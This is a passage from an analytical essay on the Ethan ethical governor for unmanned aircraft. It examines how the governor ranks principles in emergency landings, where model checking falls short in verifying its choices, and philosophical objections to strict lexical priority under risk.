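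The road's advantage also depends on having detailed concrete principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a simplified version of the emergency with only the four general principles. In that version, landing near the power lines and landing on the road each violate only "do not damage property", so the two sites are tied under the policy. If the simplified annotation had kept the damage to the aircraft that the original lists for the power lines, the road would still have ranked higher.

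### A runway with no brakes

The unmanned aircraft's brakes fail during line-up while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead on a taxiway. Runway lights are on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three routes. The table gives two sets of ranks because those in the prototype paper's text differ from those in its program listing.

| Route | What it risks | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
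|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

Under the ranks given in the text, the worst possible violation from turning left is rank 2, compared with rank 3 for turning right and rank 4 for going straight. The agent therefore turns left and risks damaging the runway lights. The right turn would presumably cross some lights too, although its annotation omits them. Adding them would make the right turn slightly worse and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

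If something blocked the way to the left, the agent would turn right, towards the member of staff, because this policy ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as worse than a collision with people. This is probably because an aircraft may have several people on board, though the agent has no information about how many. Adding up the ranks would not decide between the two routes, since both total 4.

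The program listing has the same four principles with their ranks reversed. Damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 4, airport hardware 3, people 2 and the manned aircraft 1. With these ranks, both turns risk a rank 4 violation, while going straight risks only a rank 1 violation. Under the comparison rule, the agent therefore continues along the runway toward the manned aircraft.

This is probably a slip in preparing the listing for print. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent chose to turn left, so the program they ran must have treated the manned aircraft as the gravest risk. No single ranking convention makes sense of both this listing and the one printed beside it for the intruder emergency. This one would make sense if 1 were the worst rank, but the other gives a collision with an aircraft rank 4 and breaches of the Rules of the Air rank 2, which makes sense only if higher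 numbers are worse.

The order of the principles is easy to reverse by mistake. The general list numbers them from the worst downwards, with people first, but the ranks give people the highest number, and the ≥ sign in the formal definition runs the other way again. With the order reversed, an agent using this policy could carry out every step of the comparison correctly and still choose the worst of the three routes.

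### Later versions of the rule

Later descriptions of Ethan tend to shorten the comparison rule, and some of the shortened versions lead to different plans being chosen. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey, says only that the policy puts the principles in a total order and that the agent takes the least unethical plan. It doesn't explain how to compare plans that each violate several principles. Two other summaries, both by members of the original group, do explain this.

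Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) say that the agent prefers plans that violate lower-priority principles and, if two plans violate principles of the same priority, the one with fewer violations. This most naturally means that the agent compares each plan's worst violation and, if these are equally bad, the total number of violations.

The version of the rule for comparing plans in Dennis's lecture slides on explicitly ethical reasoning first sets aside any principles that both plans violate. The plan with the worse remaining violation is the worse plan. If the worst remaining violations are equally bad, the plan that violates more principles altogether is worse. Another clause covers the case in which only one plan violates any principles. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) uses the same wording.

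All three versions agree about the low-fuel landing and the brake failure. To see where they differ, imagine a policy with two principles at rank 4, one protecting power lines and the other protecting railway lines. Hitting an object on the ground has rank 3, two of the Rules of the Air have rank 2, and damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 1. The agent has three plans:

| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
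|---|---|---|
| A | a power line, an object on the ground | 4, 3 |
| B | a railway line, both Rules of the Air | 4, 2, 2 |
| C | a power line, both Rules of the Air, own aircraft | 4, 2, 2, 1 |

Plans A and B each risk one violation at rank 4. The 2013 rule breaks this tie at rank 3, where A has a violation and B has none, so B is better. Both later versions break it by the total number of violations. A has two and B has three, so A is better. The 2013 result fits the idea of ranking more closely. If hitting an object is worse than breaking a flight rule, it is odd for two broken rules to outweigh it merely because the aircraft is also going to damage a power line or a railway.

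The other two comparisons bring out a further difference:

| Comparison | 2013 rule prefers | Worst violation, then total | Shared principles removed, then total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A | A |
| A or C | C | A | C |
| B or C | B | B | B |

The 2013 rule ranks B first, then C, then A. Dennis and Slavkovik's summary ranks A first, then B, then C. Under the version in the slides, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. C beats A because both threaten the same power line, and once the agent sets that aside, A's object on the ground is worse than anything left in C.

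Under the slides' version, every plan loses to one of the others, so no plan is the least unethical. A program's choice would depend on how it searches. If it went through the plans in order and kept the better one each time, it would pick C from the list A, B, C, but A from the list B, C, A. The planner could therefore determine the outcome by changing the order in which it sent the plans.

According to Dennis and colleagues, Ethan selects plans by the 2013 definition, so the slides are probably just a summary for an audience. However, a new agent built from the slides would behave differently. The 2013 rule cannot produce a cycle like this, because it gives each plan one fixed row of counts and compares the rows from left to right. With counts listed from rank 4 to rank 1, the rows are (1, 1, 0, 0) for A, (1, 0, 2, 0) for B and (1, 0, 2, 1) for C, and B's is the lowest.

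## What model checking shows about the choice

Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that their agent always takes the least unethical plan available, beyond showing that it chose well in three rehearsed emergencies. A model checker can test this claim only after someone writes it as a temporal formula, a logical statement about what holds at every moment of every run. They wrote such a formula in 2013 for the emergency in which an intruder matches the aircraft's turns.

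### From a claim to a formula

Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks properties written in a language that combines temporal logic with the operator B, "the agent believes". This language had no terms for plans or ethical principles, so Dennis and colleagues changed Ethan to keep beliefs about its own choices. The agent records which plans apply, which of them it has already tried for the current goal, and which principles each plan risks violating. When it selects a plan that risks violating a principle φ, it adds the belief concern(φ).

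A few extra rules let the agent derive further beliefs from these records:

- untried_plan(P) holds if plan P applies and the agent has not tried it yet.
- an_ethic_in(P, L) holds if plan P risks violating at least one principle on the list L.
- untried_plan_not_violates(L) holds if some untried plan risks violating nothing on L.
- others_violate(L) holds if there is no such plan, which means that every untried plan risks violating something on L.

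The intruder policy has four principles. φ₁ is the turn-right rule and φ₂ the 500-foot rule, both at rank 2. φ₃ forbids hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), and φ₄ forbids hitting an aircraft (rank 4). The formula for φ₃ is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

As in the head-on formula, the box means "at every future moment" and the arrow means "implies". On the left, the agent believes that its selected plan risks hitting an object on the ground. On the right, it believes that every plan it has not tried risks violating a principle in the square brackets, which list φ₃ and the one graver principle. The formula therefore means that whenever the agent selects a plan that might hit something on the ground, all its untried plans risk hitting an aircraft or something on the ground.

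The other three formulas have the same form. The list is [φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄] for φ₁, [φ₂, φ₃, φ₄] for φ₂, and [φ₄] for φ₄. When the agent has no untried plans left, others_violate is true of any list, because no plan can make it false. The agent may therefore take its last remaining plan, however bad.

In the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the planner's three plans might succeed or fail. All four formulas held. Checking each one took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states, on an iMac with a 3.06 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory.

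That is slow for so few states, at roughly 0.4 seconds each, probably because AJPF runs the agent's program to get from one state to the next. But the result applies directly to the code that will run, as with the 2011 aircraft agent. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, also point out that AJPF checks the agent beforehand, so the check doesn't slow it down in flight.

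The extra beliefs make the result slightly less direct. Dennis and colleagues call it undesirable to add beliefs and rules only for verification, because they can affect how the program runs. For example, a programmer might later write a plan whose guard accidentally depends on one of them. Engineers could remove them before flight, but then the program that flies would differ slightly from the one they checked. A richer property language would avoid the problem, but Dennis and colleagues left that for later work.

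### A worse plan that would pass

The four formulas are weaker than the claim they are meant to support. Together they ensure only that the worst violation of the chosen plan is no more serious than the worst violation of any untried plan. Ethan's comparison rule also compares the lower ranks when two plans tie at the top.

The intruder emergency contains such a tie. Once the left turn has failed, returning to base risks violating φ₄, while an emergency landing risks violating φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄. The comparison rule prefers the return to base. Suppose a faulty agent chose the landing instead, with the return to base still untried:

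| Principle the landing risks violating | What every untried plan must risk violating | Does returning to base (φ₄) qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| φ₂ | φ₂, φ₃ or φ₄ | yes |
| φ₃ | φ₃ or φ₄ | yes |
| φ₄ | φ₄ | yes |

The formula for φ₁ also holds because the landing does not break the turn-right rule, so the faulty agent passes all four checks. The formulas would catch a cruder mistake, such as returning to base before trying the left turn. The last formula would then fail, because the left turn does not risk violating φ₄.

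Dennis and colleagues don't overstate the result. They conclude from the four formulas only that the other available plans all violated something equally severe or worse, and add that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. They do not print any. One that closes this particular gap needs no new vocabulary:

□((B concern(φ₃) ∧ B concern(φ₄)) → B others_violate([φ₃]))

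The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula requires that if the chosen plan risks hitting both an aircraft and something on the ground, every untried plan also risks hitting something on the ground. Returning to base carries no such risk, so the faulty agent fails the check. A complete set would need formulas for all the ways two plans can match at the higher ranks and differ further down, and each added principle increases the number of these ways.

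The gap would be more serious in the low-fuel emergency, where the road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4. Formulas that follow the 2013 pattern would accept an agent that came down among the power lines even though the road was free.

One formula can also fail when the agent has chosen properly. The principles φ₁ and φ₂ have the same rank, but the list for φ₂ omits φ₁. If one plan broke only the 500-foot rule and another broke only the turn-right rule, the agent could properly choose either, but choosing the first would make the formula fail. This false alarm never arises here because no plan in this emergency breaks the 500-foot rule alone. Anyone who reused the pattern for another policy would need to list all principles of equal rank.

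In the abstract of their 2016 article, Dennis and colleagues state that they can formally verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. The scope of such a result depends on what the model checker can vary.

### Three ways to branch the search

In lectures, Dennis describes three model-checking searches for the aircraft example. One keeps the plans and their consequences fixed and varies whether each plan succeeds, as in the intruder check. For a given goal, a correct agent then always tries the plans in the same order (left turn, return to base, emergency landing), and runs differ only in how many it has to try.

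This is a good test of what happens after a failure, because the checker can establish that the agent drops the failed plan and chooses correctly from the rest. It tests the comparison rule poorly, since the agent is given the same three annotations every time. An agent that wrongly added up the ranks would score the left turn 2, the return to base 4 and the landing 9. It would still try them in the correct order, so no formula about its choices in this emergency could reveal the mistake. If it were short of fuel and unable to reach the road, the same agent would land among people.

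Another search also keeps the plans and consequences fixed, but some plans may be unavailable. Dennis and Fisher describe using this for the low-fuel landing, with an empty field as a fourth possible site alongside the power lines, the people and the road. Four sites give 15 combinations in which at least one is available. Dennis and Fisher checked that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available, "and so on".

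The expected results are easy to work out by hand. In eight of the 15 combinations the empty field is available, and the aircraft should take it. In six others it should choose the road or the power lines. In the last one, the field with people is the only site.

Someone who has never seen the ranks could write those expectations, so this search can reveal a bad policy as well as a bad program. It would expose the brake-failure listing with its ranks printed in reverse, because that listing would fail a check that the aircraft goes straight on only as a last resort. But the search covers only the listed sites and the consequences someone has assigned to them, so it offers no assurance about a frozen lake that isn't on the list, or a road that turns out to be busy.

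The most general search uses anonymous plans, which have no content such as "land on the road", and the checker tries every combination of principles that they might violate. Dennis reports that the group checked that the aircraft always selected the least unethical choice. Such a search would expose the agent that adds up ranks. It covers every emergency that a planner could describe with the given number of plans and the given principles, including emergencies that nobody imagined, so it is the closest of the three to the original claim. Because the plans are anonymous, however, the search cannot show whether the agent would choose the road over the people, which depends on the annotations those plans carry.

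### The cost of covering every annotation

With five principles, as in the low-fuel policy, each plan can have 2⁵ = 32 different annotations, because each principle is either at risk or not. Three plans have 32 × 32 × 32 = 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. In general the number is 2 to the power of plans times principles:

| Plans | 4 principles | 5 principles | 8 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
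| 3 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 4,294,967,296 |

Each combination is only the starting point for a run of several states, since the first plan may fail and the agent then has to choose again.

The order in which the plans arrive can affect a faulty agent's choice. An engineer could save time by ignoring order, since three plans and five principles then give only 5,984 combinations, but a checker that tried only one order could miss the cycles allowed by the version of the rule in Dennis's slides.

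Dennis and colleagues left the question of scale open in 2013. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Vivek Nallur's 2020 survey, reports that verifying four properties in the 2016 work took four days. That is more than three thousand times as long as the four formulas of 2013, which took less than two minutes altogether. The survey doesn't break the figure down, but a change from fixed to free annotations could account for the increase, since three plans and the four intruder principles have 4,096 combinations.

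Four days is not a serious obstacle for a check that engineers run once, before certification. Nallur is more worried that as unmanned aircraft take on more activities, their contexts and policies will change during operation, and model checkers cannot keep up in real time. This is a fair objection to any system that revises its policy in flight. It is a weaker objection to Ethan, because people write its policy before take-off and it does not change in flight, although every correction to the policy would require running the checks again.

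Nallur also criticises the method for assuming a single context, foreseen by the designers, and only one applicable plan. The criticism about contexts is largely right. Ethan has several contexts, one for each phase of flight, but its designers assumed that they knew them all and that none overlapped. The proof would not cover an aircraft in two contexts at once, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that plan selection would then have to change.

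The part about plans is wrong, at least as a description of the 2013 design. All three test emergencies offer the agent three plans, and the formulas compare the chosen plan with the others. If only one plan could apply, the ranking would be pointless. A better criticism would be that a check covers only as many plans as the engineers modelled. If a planner sent seven routes to an agent checked with three, the check would not cover the agent's choice.

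A general mathematical proof could remove that limit. Mermet's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* starts from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules, derives formal properties from it, and uses a proof system to show that an agent's behaviour entails them. For Ethan, such a proof would have to show that the program's selection step implements the comparison rule for any number of plans. The rule is short enough to make this plausible. Someone would still have to show that the proof applies to the running code, which AJPF examines directly.

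### A correct agent with the wrong policy

None of these searches can establish that people should rank above power lines. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which is checking that a system has been built correctly, from validation, which is checking that it is the correct system to build. For a machine that reasons about ethics, verification mostly means showing that it always takes the least bad option according to its theory. Validation means showing that its rules are the right ones, which Dennis and Fisher approach by looking at specific scenarios with an agreed answer.

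The search over anonymous plans is part of verification, while the landing check, which tests whether the aircraft uses the road only when it has no empty field, is part of validation. The landing check supports the policy only as far as people agree with the expected answers. Hardly anybody would object to landing in an empty field rather than on a road, but when every option does serious harm, there may be no agreed answer to check against.

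Dennis and Fisher illustrate verification without validation with the robot that steps in when a person walks towards danger. The robot ranked its possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The group chose these laws, which have known shortcomings, only as a test case.

For each law, the checker tried three possibilities for every pair of tasks: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives 27 combinations for each law. The group verified that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or the second. Dennis and Fisher observe that this shows the robot followed its preferences, but not whether anybody would want those preferences.

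Dennis and Fisher use the smart home that would not evacuate to show why validation needs its own checks, even after the people affected have approved the values. They tried to verify that the home would always evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day or other background conditions. The home failed because it treated the lights as a bad means to a good end. It was following its doctrine correctly, but the programmers had not fully grasped what the doctrine implied, and Dennis and Fisher suspect that many readers would have missed it too.

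The system's designers could not agree on how to fix the fault when they first published the work. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of having the lights on. The bad effect would then no longer be a means to the evacuation, and the doctrine would allow it. Model checking could show what follows from describing the world this way, but not whether to do so.

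Another way to validate a machine is to compare its answers with human judgement. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" from earlier work, which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. This test does not depend on the machine's own ranking, but it covers only the dilemmas it poses, and its result depends on which ethicist answers them.

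Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat its checks as it learns, running through standard scenarios and flagging any preferences that conflict with standard ethics. The low-fuel landing would suit this, because checking its 15 combinations takes far less work than checking the 32,768 sets of annotations.

### A drone above a stadium

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, 2023) applies model checking to emergencies in which people share control with the aircraft. It models two teams that use drones to search a disaster area. The model has 11 agents: three drones, three "bronze" commanders who watch the video and can take manual control, two "silver" commanders who set the tasks, two planning programs, and the environment.

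MCMAS, a checker designed for systems of many agents, took about 9.5 seconds to check a model with 31 formulas and roughly 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. AJPF needed more than twice as long for one formula and 54 states. But MCMAS examines a description of the system in its own modelling language and handles huge sets of states together, whereas AJPF steps through the agent's program. The MCMAS result applies to a real drone only if the drone's software behaves as the description does.

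In one dilemma, a drone is above a football stadium during a match, with a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium and hurt players and spectators, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small civilian aircraft carrying passengers. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn note that the second option might not harm anybody, since the aircraft may survive the collision.

The engineer gives each consequence a whole number, called its utility, with negative numbers for harm. The model can then apply either a utilitarian principle, which permits the action whose consequence has the highest utility, or a do-no-harm principle, which permits only actions whose consequences have a utility of zero or more. If the engineer gives both crashes negative numbers, the do-no-harm principle permits neither, and the drone is in the same position as an aircraft whose governor vetoes every landing.

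One of the formulas for this dilemma has the form

AG(evaluate consequences → AX(explain actions))

AG means "at every state on every path", and AX means "in every possible next state". The formula requires that after the drone evaluates a particular set of consequences, it moves to the matching set of permitted actions. This is again verification, so if the engineer had given the stadium the better number by mistake, the model could still pass the corresponding check and send the drone into the crowd.

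The same kind of mistake could happen with Ethan. Its brake-failure policy ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as worse than a collision with people, which is defensible when one staff member is standing beside the runway. If somebody reused that ranking in flight, the agent would choose the stadium, and a proof that it always takes the least unethical plan would still hold.

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn recognise that an engineer's choice of numbers may be biased and recommend basing the numbers on safety regulations or codes of conduct. This helps where such documents compare the harms in question, but the 500-foot rule does not, because it treats people and structures equally. They also acknowledge that the engineer who builds the model judges, from simulations and counterexamples, whether it has resolved a dilemma correctly, and they call for a stronger measure.

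Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's model covers who is in control, which the checks on Ethan leave out. A bronze commander can ask to fly a drone by hand, but the drone rejects the request if it is avoiding an emergency or its battery is low. In another dilemma, a failing drone can come down on the team's own hangar, which is full of critical equipment, or on a public car park. It must request the silver commander's permission before it hits the hangar, and if the commander refuses, it crashes into the car park. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn show a counterexample in which the commander refuses, and use it to explain to the engineer why the drone may not choose the hangar. For an unmanned aircraft with a remote pilot, rules about handing over control may matter as much as the ranking of landing sites.

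### Formal machine ethics in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses ranked principles. Drechsler and Plump cite Ethan to show that formal verification can prove an agent chooses the most ethical plan under a given policy. Their own program compares actions by the same rule as Ethan, with the misprint corrected. If the actions match at every level, the program reports that the ethical model does not determine a choice, so that a person can step in or add another property. In the simplified low-fuel emergency, where the road and the power lines tie, a remote pilot would learn that the ranking had not settled which to choose.

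Drechsler and Plump want to use such checks throughout the training of AI models. This is harder for a large language model than for Ethan, a short program with explicit beliefs, because a language model has no comparable list of reasons to inspect. They consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques, so they propose checking the parts around the models, such as interfaces, tool calls and safety-critical decisions. The guarantees from these checks, like those for Ethan, hold only relative to the chosen specification and the model of the world.

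Ghosh and Smith (2025) use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*. They build models whose actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and query the models in temporal logic. According to Drechsler and Plump, Ghosh and Smith's later work adds changing contexts and several agents, and includes an unmanned aircraft as a case study. These categories suit rules that an aircraft can always obey, but are less useful when every landing breaks a rule, unless someone also ranks the forbidden actions.

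Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, apply similar logic to whole systems. Drechsler and Plump report that they used automated theorem proving to examine fairness and explainability in loan prediction and in COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These properties concern how a system treats many people over time, so a formula about a single choice between three plans could not express them.

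Other projects use SLEEC rules, which state their exceptions explicitly in a "when–then–unless" structure and are named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) add delays and a way to suspend a rule temporarily, and produce a directly executable model. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), using firefighting drones as their example, enforce such rules and let people add or remove them while the system is running. This partly answers Nallur's objection about changing policies. However, somebody has to think of each "unless" exception beforehand, whereas in Ethan the exception to the turn-right rule follows from the ranks.

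Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects to starting from a list of principles. Olson argues that rules such as "do not harm" ignore an agent's purpose, and that starting from a list assumes people can write down all their moral intuitions. Olson instead formalises a procedure from Immanuel Kant's ethics and demonstrates it on three cases. The logic evaluates an action together with its purpose, and needs background facts but no built-in moral rules. The objection about purpose has limited force against a civilian aircraft whose only aim is to get down safely, but the objection about lists is harder to answer. If nobody thought to include a principle about starting a forest fire, for example, no annotation could refer to it, and a search through all 32,768 combinations would not reveal the omission.

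## What a strict ordering of principles assumes

Model checking can show that the agent takes the least unethical plan under its ethical policy, but somebody who lives near the landing site will also want to know whether that plan is ethically the best one available. Even if the ranks are sensible and the annotations accurate, this conclusion needs five further premises:

1. No number of violations of lower-ranked principles outweighs one violation of a higher-ranked principle.
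2. The extent of a violation does not matter, so hitting fifty people is no worse than hitting one.
3. The probability of a violation does not matter, so a plan that might hit somebody is as bad as one that certainly will.
4. When plans violate principles of the same rank, the number of principles shows how bad each plan is.
5. Every pair of principles has an order, and the aircraft is in exactly one context, which it knows.

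For each premise, it is easy to imagine a landing where it fails, but a false premise matters only if it changes the choice. In the examples below, a set such as {5, 3} lists the ranks of the principles that a plan risks violating. The ranks come from the low-fuel policy, which ranks people 5, critical infrastructure 4, objects on the ground 3 and the aircraft itself 1. The examples omit the 500-foot rule because it applies to every landing here.

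### A slight injury against a hospital's power supply

Suppose a small, slow aircraft is short of fuel and can reach only two fields. One field has a walker in it, whom the aircraft might knock over and bruise. The power line to a hospital runs across the other. The annotations are {5} for the walker and {4} for the line, so the agent cuts the line.

Defenders of lexical priority usually have a different sort of case in mind. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, takes "lives over headaches" as the standard example, meaning that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to spare any number of people a mild headache. Smith reports that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this obviously true, while Alastair Norcross has argued against it. In the landing example, by contrast, the trivial harm has the higher rank, because "do not collide with people" covers a bruise as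 well as a death.

The best reply is that losing the power also harms people. If the planner adds the patients to the annotation, the power line becomes {5, 4}, the two fields tie at rank 5, and the agent lands near the walker. That seems right, but the planner has to know whether the hospital has a generator and how long it would last. It also has to decide where to stop tracing consequences, because an aircraft on a public road may hold up an ambulance, so the road could get a rank 5 violation too.

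This could lead the agent to a bad choice in the original low-fuel emergency. If the annotations include indirect harm to people, the road is {5, 4}, the field with power lines is {5, 4, 3, 1}, and the field with people is still {5}. All three tie at rank 5, and only the field with people avoids rank 4, so the more careful annotations would make the agent land among the people.

A better repair is to split the principle, ranking serious injury above critical infrastructure and slight injury below it. Premise 1 is then much more plausible, but it still requires a sharp line between serious and slight injury. A marginal difference in severity at that line would determine whether an injury outranks a whole city's power supply or ranks below a single pylon.

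### Fifty people, or one person and a fence

Suppose one field has fifty people in it, and another has one person and a fence. Their annotations are {5} and {5, 3}. The fields tie at rank 5, so the fence decides between them, and the agent lands in the field with fifty people.

Some philosophers deny that numbers matter. In a 1977 article, *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He reasoned that no one would lose more than their own life, so the five deaths were not a greater loss that would oblige anyone to save the five instead of the one.

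However, Taurek's view doesn't support the agent's choice. Tossing a coin would give each of the 51 people an even chance of being spared, whereas the agent always endangers the fifty to protect a fence.

Derek Parfit replied to Taurek that people who save the larger group already give everyone equal weight, and that this is why more people count for more. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed an argument from ties. If one person is in danger on each side, their claims balance. If adding a second person to one side still leaves the choice a toss-up, that person's life has made no difference to it, which is hard to justify to them. Ethan lets other considerations, such as a fence, break a tie between people, but it does not let another 49 people break one.

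An engineer could give up premise 2 without giving up lexical priority. Smith describes scoring outcomes on several scales, ranked by importance. One death scores −1 on the first scale, two deaths score −2, and headaches appear only on the second scale, which matters only if the first is tied. Two deaths are therefore worse than one, but no number of headaches is as bad as one death. The aircraft's agent could likewise compare the number of people at risk before it considered fences.

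Using exact head counts would fix the choice between the two fields, but it would require counting people from the air. Lower-ranked principles would also matter less often. A field with 50 people and a field with 51 currently tie, so the agent considers whether either landing would also cut a hospital's power. With a head count, the agent would choose the field with 50 even if landing there would cut a hospital's power.

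### A one-in-10,000 chance of hitting somebody

An aircraft can land on open grass beside a footpath, with a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a walker and no other risk. Its only alternative is a greenhouse, which it would certainly destroy. The grass is {5} and the greenhouse is {3}, so the agent destroys the greenhouse. It would make the same choice even if the chance were one in a billion.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that the 2016 version of the aircraft agent ignores how likely each outcome is. It therefore cannot distinguish large risks to people from small ones. Smith imagines a doctor with three drugs that would all cure a patient, but with different chances of causing a fatal reaction: 20%, 1% and far less than 1%. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. If a planner annotated the treatments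 as it annotates landings, it would mark all three {5}, and Ethan could pick any of them.

Using probabilities in place of counts would solve the doctor's problem. The agent would first compare the chances of hitting somebody, and move down a rank only if they were equal. But two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the agent would hardly ever use the lower four ranks. It would choose a landing with a 1.00% chance of hitting somebody over one with a 1.01% chance, even if the first would also black out a town.

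Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of risk. Michael Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised it for theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. In their example, as Michael Huemer describes it, a skier endangers several people's lives, but it is uncertain whether the skier is doing so on purpose. The skier's intent could determine whether killing the skier to save the others is forbidden.

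Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory with a lexical priority, and considers three ways to treat an act that might violate the higher principle:

- **Any chance counts.** This is far too strict, since almost every act has some chance of violating almost any principle. Somebody may be asleep in the long grass of an apparently empty field.
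- **Only certainty counts.** The higher principle then almost never applies. An aircraft could accept a 99% chance of hitting somebody if that saved enough property.
- **A chance counts above some limit.** Below the limit, the agent may weigh the risk against other considerations. Above it, nothing can justify the risk.

Ethan is supposed to treat any chance of violating a principle as a violation, because an annotation lists every principle that a plan "risks" violating. In practice, somebody has already decided how likely a violation must be before it is listed. The published annotation for the empty public road does not mention people, although a car could come round the bend. This limit is unstated, so two annotators might apply different ones.

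### Why a limit on risk is not enough

Suppose the designers set the limit at 0.01, or one in a hundred. An aircraft glides low over a footbridge, with a 0.006 chance of hitting somebody, and then lands beside a campsite, with another 0.006 chance. Each step is within the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of hitting somebody at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.006)² = 0.011964,

or about 0.012, which is over the limit. Huemer's objection is that this breaks a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If one act is right whether or not you do another, and the other is right whether or not you do the first, it should be right to do both. For the aircraft, the answer would also depend on whether the planner described the manoeuvre as one plan or two.

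Huemer argues that applying the limit to the whole sequence of acts, which is the natural reply, would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if a court punished people only when the chance of their innocence was a thousandth of the limit, it would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. The risks of emergency landings also add up. If a fleet makes 1,000 of them, each with a 0.006 chance of hitting somebody, the chance of at least one casualty is 99.8%. To keep the whole fleet's risk under 0.01, each landing would have to carry a risk of about one in 100,000. An aircraft's permitted landing sites would then depend on how often other aircraft had made emergency landings.

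Another reply limits the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. Huemer tests this with a soldier who has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 people inside are innocent, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face a risk above 10%, the soldier may not shoot the one man but may destroy a city.

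The same thing can happen with a landing. Suppose an aircraft that comes down in a crowd of 200 is certain to hit exactly one person, and each is equally likely to be hit. Each person's risk is 0.005, within the limit of 0.01. If the aircraft came down in the next field instead, a lone walker there would face a risk of 0.011, which is over the limit. The aircraft would therefore have to land in the crowd, where it is certain to hit someone, rather than in the field, where there is a 98.9% chance that it hits nobody.

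A limit can also fail to account for how many people a disaster would affect. *Absolutist AI* (2023) objects that an agent which disregards small risks treats a small chance of killing one person like the same chance of killing a billion. Above the limit, the agent must always take the smaller risk, regardless of the other consequences. If one landing had a 0.020 chance of hitting somebody and another had a 0.021 chance, the aircraft would have to choose the first even if that landing would destroy the hospital's power supply.

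Smith has the most developed defence of lexical priority against these objections, building on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). That paper argues that strict priorities can guide risky choices and, as Smith describes it, lets people ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith shows that which risks fall below such a limit depends on how finely somebody divides the outcomes. If ten of ten million identical pills are poisoned and the rest are painkillers, the chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, too high to ignore under a rule that anyone may ignore outcomes less likely than one in five million. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and the rule allows someone to ignore all ten. A planner could do the same with a footpath by listing its northern and southern halves separately.

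Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than those that are merely improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. Picking a particular poisoned pill at random from the pile would not need one, so the agent can no longer ignore the danger by dividing it into many improbable outcomes. A walker's presence on a public footpath also needs no special explanation, so the agent could not ignore the risk of hitting one even if it were one in 10,000. It might ignore the chance of hitting somebody inside a locked reservoir compound at midnight. The agent would still use probabilities to weigh the remaining outcomes.

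This repair needs somebody to judge how abnormal each outcome would be. It also has trouble with large fleets. On Smith's account, the possibility that at least one of several events happens is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so if each event can be ignored, that possibility can be too. If a million flights each have a one-in-a-million chance of a freak accident that the agent may ignore, the agent may also ignore the chance that at least one such accident happens, which is about 63%. Smith argues only that decision theory can represent lexical priority, not that anything really has it.

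Huemer would give up lexical priority altogether. If violating a principle with certainty has a finite weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. Protecting people can still have a very high weight, so the agent would protect them in all but extreme cases. Huemer includes W. D. Ross's duties among the theories that can work this way, since enough of one consideration can always outweigh another. On this reading, Ethan's strict ranking departs from the ethics that inspired it.

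### Counting a fence and a crop

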